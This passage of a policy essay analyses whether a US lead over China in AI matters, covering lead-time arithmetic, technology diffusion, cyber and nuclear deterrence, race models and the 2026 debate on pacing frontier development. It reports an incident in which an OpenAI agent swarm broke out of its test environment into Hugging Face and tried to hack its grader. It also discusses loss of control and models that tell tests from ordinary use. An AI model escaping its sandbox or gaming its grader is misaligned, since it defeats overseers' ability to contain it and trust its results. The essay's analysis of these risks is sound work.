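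AI may also be worse at research than its test scores suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper. On checkable tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. They also see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so AI may catch up on open-ended work later.

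### What happens to a six-month lead

Even a loop that works perfectly doesn't automatically lengthen a lead. Suppose America starts six units ahead, where one unit is the progress a lab used to make in a month. AI then doubles the American pace. China gets a speed-up too when it reaches the level at which the American one began. The table shows the position after two years.

| Assumption | Gap in capability | Lead time |
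|---|---|---|
| No speed-up in either country | 6 units | 6 months |
| Both countries double their pace | 12 units | 6 months |
| China has fewer chips, so its pace rises by only half | 21 units | 14 months |
| Both double, but after one year China steals methods that are three months old | 6 units | 3 months |
| Both double, but progress stops 36 units above the American starting level | 0 | none |

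When both countries double their pace, the gap in capability doubles but the lead time stays at six months, because China goes through the same speed-up six months later. The lead time grows only if China's speed-up is weaker than America's. If the two countries share all their methods and differ only in chips, faster progress shortens the lead. By the earlier formula, a compute ratio of 6 gives a lead of about eight months when effective compute grows 16-fold a year, but only four months when it grows 256-fold.

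Still, a six-month lead could become much more valuable than it is now. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. This is the strongest reason to care about a small lead, and it also makes theft far more valuable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A lab that wants its lead to compound therefore needs good security at least as much as more chips.

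### Jeffrey Ding and the slow spread of electricity

Ding's case against premise 5 is about what happens after a country has invented something, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving for decades. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that these technologies change the balance of power slowly and favour the countries that spread them most widely.

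Ding's main example is the period before the First World War. Germany led the world in chemicals and was very strong in electrical engineering, the most glamorous industries of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power, largely, Ding argues, because it spread machine tools and standardised production through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't become the leading power either, while American companies used computers across more of the economy. A government that accepts this theory would shift some of its attention from its best lab to its technical colleges.

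Electricity shows why the spread takes so long. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. By 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Ding found that electrification also took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through striking new weapons.

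Ding applies this to Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He objects to the claim that the next two years will settle the contest, since Amodei's 2025 essay expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and such predictions tend to get pushed back. He also rejects the claim that an army can field a new AI capability in weeks. And he doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. China has giant cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", and he thinks China's armed forces also use civilian technology less efficiently than America's do.

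Cloud use is a reasonable guide to how quickly offices will adopt AI, but a poorer one for factories. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If American firms do adopt AI faster, as Ding's evidence suggests, a Chinese model almost as good as theirs is less of a threat than Anthropic fears, but the United States has another advantage to protect.

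One objection to Ding is that AI may spread faster than electricity did, because software reaches customers over existing networks and AI can do some of the installation work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Electricity sales never grew that fast, but revenue growth doesn't show that companies have reorganised around AI, and reorganisation was the slowest part of adopting electricity.

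Ding discusses recursive self-improvement only briefly, as a reader pointed out under his essay. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they had to redesign their jobs. Ding reasons that a whole economy would take much longer to adjust. That seems right, but recursive self-improvement requires only a few AI labs to adjust, and their staff are among the quickest to adopt new tools. AI could therefore improve explosively inside those labs while hospitals and ministries change at their usual speed.

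### Adoption and exports

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect institutions to determine how soon it has its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much sooner but clinical trials take years. They think the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI in many safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, a country could gain more from better drug regulators and quicker building permits than from a better model.

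Faster adoption can outweigh a lead in models. Suppose America is eight months ahead, but its rival takes a fifth less time to put a new capability to wide use. If adoption takes America ten years, the rival needs eight and gets the benefits 16 months earlier, despite its late start. If adoption takes America two years, the rival needs about 19 months and finishes about three months after America. They finish at the same time if American adoption takes 40 months. An eight-month lead therefore matters a lot for software that spreads in a year, but very little for anything that requires new factories or new laws.

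A lead of a few months in AI models gives an exporter little hold over its customers. Customers abroad often don't need the best model, so many buy whatever handles routine work cheaply, and changing to another model may take a programmer an afternoon. Chips and data centres tie buyers down for years, so America's advantage in hardware is worth more for exports than its advantage in models. The American government hopes to sell the two as one package. Ding thinks that is unrealistic, since companies already combine American and Chinese products. For example, the American search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

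Selling AI abroad brings in money for research and some political leverage, but it may not spread the seller's political system. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that technology will spread Chinese authoritarianism with the old American hope that the internet would make China free. In their view, both overestimate technology's effect on governments.

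### Cyber operations

A lead of months could matter most in cyberattack and defence, because they require building hardly anything. A model that finds a flaw in a program can write the code to exploit it the same day. Kimi K3 also trailed American models by more in this field than overall.

The leader can use such a lead to attack or to defend. Its value for defence depends on whether it is longer than the time needed to find and repair the flaws. A six-month lead is ample for a browser maker that can update most of its users within a month, but almost useless to a power company whose control systems run for 20 years without an update. An attacker's advantage also fades, because every attack the victim notices reveals what to repair.

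Better AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers. Ding cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that growing investment in finding software flaws may favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one. If the defender has already repaired ten, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one of the rest. That chance falls to 75 per cent with 18 repaired, 50 per cent with 19, and zero with all 20. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, so a defender with a slightly better model and a few months to use it can gain a great deal.

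The most valuable target in a war would be the enemy's command systems. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon accepts that a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, if it could block all enemy intrusions while disabling the enemy's communications. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

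### Other weapons and nuclear deterrence

Most other military uses take longer. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He suspects that the greatest military gain would go to the country that used AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which he thinks depends more on its government than on its AI models. An early lead can still help in a war. Drones helped Azerbaijan to take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine to hold off Russia. In a war over Taiwan, better targeting could let China disable American forces in the region in the first days, before they could adapt.

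Fearon mainly argues that no lead in AI is likely to let one nuclear power conquer another. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, strength and skill decided great-power wars. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

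An AI leader could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons, or with a nearly perfect defence. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and other targets, and each attack independently has a 99 per cent chance of success. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent reliability it is 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. The leader could not know which figure was right, because it could not rehearse such an attack, and the rival could meanwhile add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle one in.

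This argument is weakest if AI improves very quickly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear powers have always had time to protect their forces because military technology improved slowly. Self-improving AI might push one country's weapons research years or decades ahead before its rival could respond. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that seeking dominance was a gamble unlikely to succeed, but that a very fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability".

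Fearon's argument is still the stronger one, though it is less certain than he suggests. The leader would have to turn its discoveries into thousands of working sensors and missiles, which takes factories and time. The weaker side could respond by sending more of its existing submarines to sea or moving its launchers more often. It would also have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) derives this danger from the very assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive.

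Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival but little else. A threat of nuclear war over espionage or lost export markets is not credible, so a lead could still bring large gains in those areas. Those gains would fall well short of Bostrom's definition. Mateusz adds that even overwhelmingly strong countries often fail to make others obey, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

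### Short and long timelines

The value of a lead depends on when AI will change national power. Many forecasts now give earlier dates for advanced AI. Mostly because of the METR study, Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier that year thought it was probably most of a decade away. Ding, however, thinks AI may take ten years or more to make a real difference to national power.

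On a short timeline, the leads that matter are in compute, unreleased models and the secrecy of methods. Chip controls are most useful then, because they work within a year or two and China can't replace the missing chips before the 2030s. Their main long-run drawback, a stronger Chinese chip industry, arrives too late to matter. Adoption across the economy would matter less, except in the armed forces and the software that everyone depends on.

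On a long timeline, an eight-month lead in 2026 will matter about as little as a lead in electric motors in 1890. A country's position will depend on how widely it uses AI, how many engineers it trains, how much it can manufacture and whether its allies still trust it. Chip controls look worse on this timeline because, as Ding argues, they give China more reason to build an industry that later controls can't affect. Selling chips looks better because it would slow Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare.

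A government has to choose without knowing which timeline it is on. Suppose that strict controls bring a benefit *B* if the timeline is short and do harm *C* if it is long. They are worth having when the probability of a short timeline is greater than

C/(B + C)

If the harm would be half as large as the benefit, the threshold is one third. Lifland and colleagues would put the probability well above that, and Ding would probably put it below. They could therefore disagree about chip controls even if they agreed about all of the controls' effects.

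A lead matters most when AI changes what countries can do to each other, which may be long after the labs automate their research. If research speeds up in 2027 but armies and factories take until the 2040s to absorb the results, a few months' lead in models would help mainly in cyber operations. Controls would then allow time to repair software, but the contest would still depend mostly on adoption. Protecting models from theft, repairing critical software and teaching more people to use AI well would help whether the decisive years come before 2030 or long after. None of these measures gives China a new reason to build its own chips.

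## Whether seeking a lead makes AI safer or more dangerous

A country that is ahead can also use part of its lead to slow down and work on making its AI safe, and still finish first. Premise 6 rests largely on this safety-margin argument, which holds that a close race makes companies and governments reckless and that a wide lead gives them time to be careful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. Amodei gave example figures in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making American systems safe.

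Amodei thought that if the United States and China were level in AI, each would have sound economic and military reasons to keep developing it. He called it "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if American law slowed development there. A country can stay ahead by speeding up, but that leaves it less time to be careful. Holding its rival back avoids this problem, so he favoured export controls, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

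### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

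A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower holds back as long as

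s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. A lead of Δ = 1 equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If that gain were 12 months (an illustrative figure), the risk of disaster would be:

| Lead | Enmity e = 1 | Enmity e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
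| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

So the safety-margin argument works in this model, but halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance decides who is ahead. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*, where a large *μ* means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε of risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), so with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

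The table gives this case and three variations on it, each with a single change from the first row.

| Average risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill counts twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

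Knowing how capable the teams are raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety. This is a problem for arms control, which depends on openness. But when enmity is low, full openness can be safer than private knowledge, as the second row shows.

In the model, the gap that matters is between the first and second teams, and in 2026 both are American. A two-year lead over China would leave OpenAI and Anthropic as close to each other as before, and just as tempted to cut corners. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the Western companies, but that nothing similar binds Washington and Beijing. It would therefore take a government to use a lead over China for safety, because a single company that slowed down would mostly lose ground to its American competitors.

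### When a rival is behind but not beaten

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead never does harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reached a less reassuring result with a model in which the race unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, either state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger but riskier one. A disaster harms both states.

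The trailing state doesn't gamble on safety if the two states are only moderately hostile or if it is very weak, and the risk is then lower than in a close race. If the two are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it can't win any other way, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to runners near the finish. A runner a little way behind is the most tempted to take a short cut, because those at the back have given up and those who are neck and neck can still win honestly.

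China in 2026 looks most like that runner. It is months behind, has excellent engineers and deeply distrusts the US. On this model, controls that extended the US lead from eight months to ten might make China more reckless, while controls that left it two years behind, with few chips, might make it give up the gamble. On Rhodium's projections, the smaller extension is more likely unless Chinese chip production stays weak.

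Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose a state is using a version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because a stronger version carries a 40 per cent risk. If researchers cut the stronger version's risk to 20 per cent, the state may switch to it, raising the total risk from 5 to 20 per cent. Further safety improvements then reduce that risk. Enmity is the only factor with a consistent effect, in that more of it never makes anyone safer.

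### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would bring three dangers: a rival may take the lead, the race may end in war, and humans may lose control of the AI.

The risk of being overtaken is a weak objection to racing by itself, since a country that doesn't race can be overtaken too. The objection is stronger if American racing would cause China to race, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues it would. Supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But if China would hold back as long as America did, American racing would create a competitor that America would not otherwise face.

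War could start through misjudgement. AI strength is so hard to measure that both governments may expect to win, and automated weapons leave less time to think. Wang Zhiyuan (王智远, 2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), relays a CNN report that a military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026, during the American conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

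Rendall and his co-authors think a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI is less likely, because both countries have nuclear weapons and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The new danger is loss of control. Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, and mostly can't see why it does it. A model may pursue the right goal in training and a different one later, and frontier models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race leaves less time to solve this problem and makes the outcome depend on the least careful developer. If ten developers each have an independent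 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race no matter how large a catastrophe they risk causing. The catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, so a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't escape it by waiting.

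Rendall and his co-authors also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to stand by while America builds superintelligence, and requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety work.

### Race talk and regulation

There is good reason to doubt that second condition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said too many rules could "kill a transformative industry". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

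Abiri identifies three assumptions behind this belief: a lead gained through deregulation will last, rules slow companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He disputes the first by citing a performance gap that fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Such percentages can't be converted into time, but estimates in months also show a short lead. He disputes the second by arguing that environmental rules helped to create Tesla and BYD. That is one favourable case, and a rule that makes a lab wait before it uses a new model would slow the lab down by design. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a model that gets out of control, or that a terrorist uses to make a weapon, harms the country that built it first.

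According to the safety-margin argument, a country with a lead will feel free to regulate. President Trump's first response in 2026 was nearly the opposite. In September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that thinks this way will try to protect any lead rather than regulate, even if the lead grows. Still, the White House has since issued an accord that encourages AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

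### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different way to prevent a reckless race in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. This might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and end with strikes on data centres. Since every state would know this, none would gain much from trying. The three called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They feared that without it, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

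If this argument is right, a large lead is itself dangerous. China would have more reason to attack as America came closer to a decisive advantage, and it would be most tempted to do so during the months that Amodei wanted to spend on safety.

Deterrence of this kind is much less reliable than the nuclear kind. A missile launch is visible within minutes, whereas AI research that speeds itself up inside a company may look like ordinary computing. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a determined rival. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. The proposal also conflicts with good security, because a lab that can keep Chinese spies away from its models can keep saboteurs away too. Covert sabotage could plausibly delay a rival by weeks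 or months, but it is implausible that a threat would reliably stop everyone from trying.

### The 2026 debate about pacing

Slowing AI development became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over the entire internet. He also thought AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps: each company would host outside evaluators with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on standards and speed limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

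Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, and he expected America to keep its lead. Doing both is hard, because a leader that slows down can gain no more time than its lead before the follower catches up. A country that is six months ahead can gain six months by stopping for that long or by running at three-quarters speed for two years. The American lead in mid-2026 was about four to eight months. America could gain a year or two and stay ahead only if its lead grew, if China slowed down too, or if Chinese labs relied so heavily on copying that they slowed down whenever American labs did.

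His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as answering that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the main training run of its next model by six weeks and adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

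#### Whether a compute advantage pays for a slowdown

The most detailed case that the US can pace AI development without giving up its advantage over China is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Pacing here means capping the compute that labs use for research while they go on selling and using AI. Parrack argues that the main US advantage is in compute, where he puts the ratio at nine to one, and that the US lead of a few months in research matters less. ChinaTalk's middle estimate of the compute ratio is six to one.

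He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because researchers learn less from ten experiments run at once than from ten run in sequence, so he thinks the American lab is about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with two-sevenths of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

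Parrack adds that pacing may slow labs down less than it seems to. Accidents have already set OpenAI back weeks or months through forced pauses and a cancelled release, and the company has had to warn more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase any lead suddenly.

He considers three serious objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If the largest Chinese lab has a quarter of China's chips, a national project would have four times as many as that lab, and slightly more than the leading American lab. Washington could respond by letting American labs pool their compute too, but it would probably have to relax competition law first.

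Export controls might also fail while America is holding back. If America's total compute fell from nine times China's to three times, as in Rhodium's worst case for 2030, and the gap between labs shrank in proportion, the American lab would have only about 1.2 times the compute of its Chinese rival and hardly any advantage in speed. Holding back therefore makes it more important to enforce the controls.

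The last objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. Estimates of its lead over Kimi K3 alone ranged from 1.5 to more than five months, so a government could easily use up more months than it had. Parrack's figures imply that a lab running at 1.9 times its rival's speed could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months, but that assumes the faster lab's methods stay secret. If Chinese labs learn each new idea immediately, more compute gives America a fixed lead but no continuing advantage in speed.

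#### The reply that the lead is too short

The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The American lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group also estimated how much time each measure would gain, but its figures are all medians with wide uncertainty.

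| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The longer waiting period would fit within the present American lead, though it might use up most of it. America can act alone if a few months of extra safety work are enough, but if the work takes years, no projected lead is long enough, including Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months.

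Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. But pausing before any agreement also gives China a reason to drag out the talks.

Critics have also objected to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Rules that hold all companies to the same pace tend to keep the current leader ahead. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but he doesn't conclude that pacing is wrong.

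### Whether denial and cooperation conflict

Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead. Ding thinks that chip controls undermine such talks, and Qing Yuan made the same complaint from the Chinese side in *Qiushi*. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead allows more safety, but greater enmity can cancel the gain. If dropping all precautions would save a year, a lead of eight months at an enmity of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.83. If controls stretch the lead to ten months but raise enmity to 1, the safety level is still 0.83, so the controls have not improved safety.

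So far, denial has not prevented talks. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in early September 2026. Less than two weeks later, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments had agreed to keep discussing AI safety. The November rule on remote access did not stop the Shenzhen summit either. Wang Zhiyuan reports that the American trade representative kept chip controls off the September agenda. This counts against the strongest form of Ding's claim. But the talks have only covered measures that required little sacrifice from either side, and a slowdown would require China to accept a lasting disadvantage while it was behind.

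China would need something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members get help with civilian nuclear technology. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, this prevents a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. That is a problem for Anthropic's view, since a very large lead may leave the leader with little reason to offer anything. It is also a problem for total denial, because chips and know-how are the most obvious things America could offer.

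Any deal would also depend on how quickly each side could catch the other cheating. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all competitors joined, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes this exchange, models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. It notes that the model may also fit countries.

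In the model, each firm weighs the profit growth from further progress against the risk of disaster. If another year of progress would raise its profits by 20 per cent, it carries on while the yearly risk of disaster is below 20 per cent. Above that, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by the 20 per cent threshold at the latest. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn of each other's decisions slowly, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who never stops. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

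Some ways of denying chips to China would also make AI training easier to monitor. Chips that report their location would help catch smugglers and could help inspectors check compliance with a limit on training. Controls that push China to make its own chips would make monitoring harder, since Chinese factories have no reason to build in a feature that reports to Washington.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

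Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American officials had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety. He thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, which was worthwhile, but that achieving more would take compelling evidence of danger. The two governments had already agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Biden and Xi declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

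Trump and Xi went somewhat further in 2026. Their two-day summit in Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

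On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the competition to continue. After the Shenzhen summit, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two leaders had extended the 2024 principle of human involvement from nuclear weapons to all military decisions that use AI.

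An incident channel could prevent the kind of mistake that nearly led American troops to board the Chinese ship, if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Wang Zhiyuan reported in late September that the two governments had not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that Beijing would not accept a definition set by Washington alone.

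None of these measures limits what either country may build. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That would require each government to let the other check its largest data centres, and neither has publicly offered to allow this.
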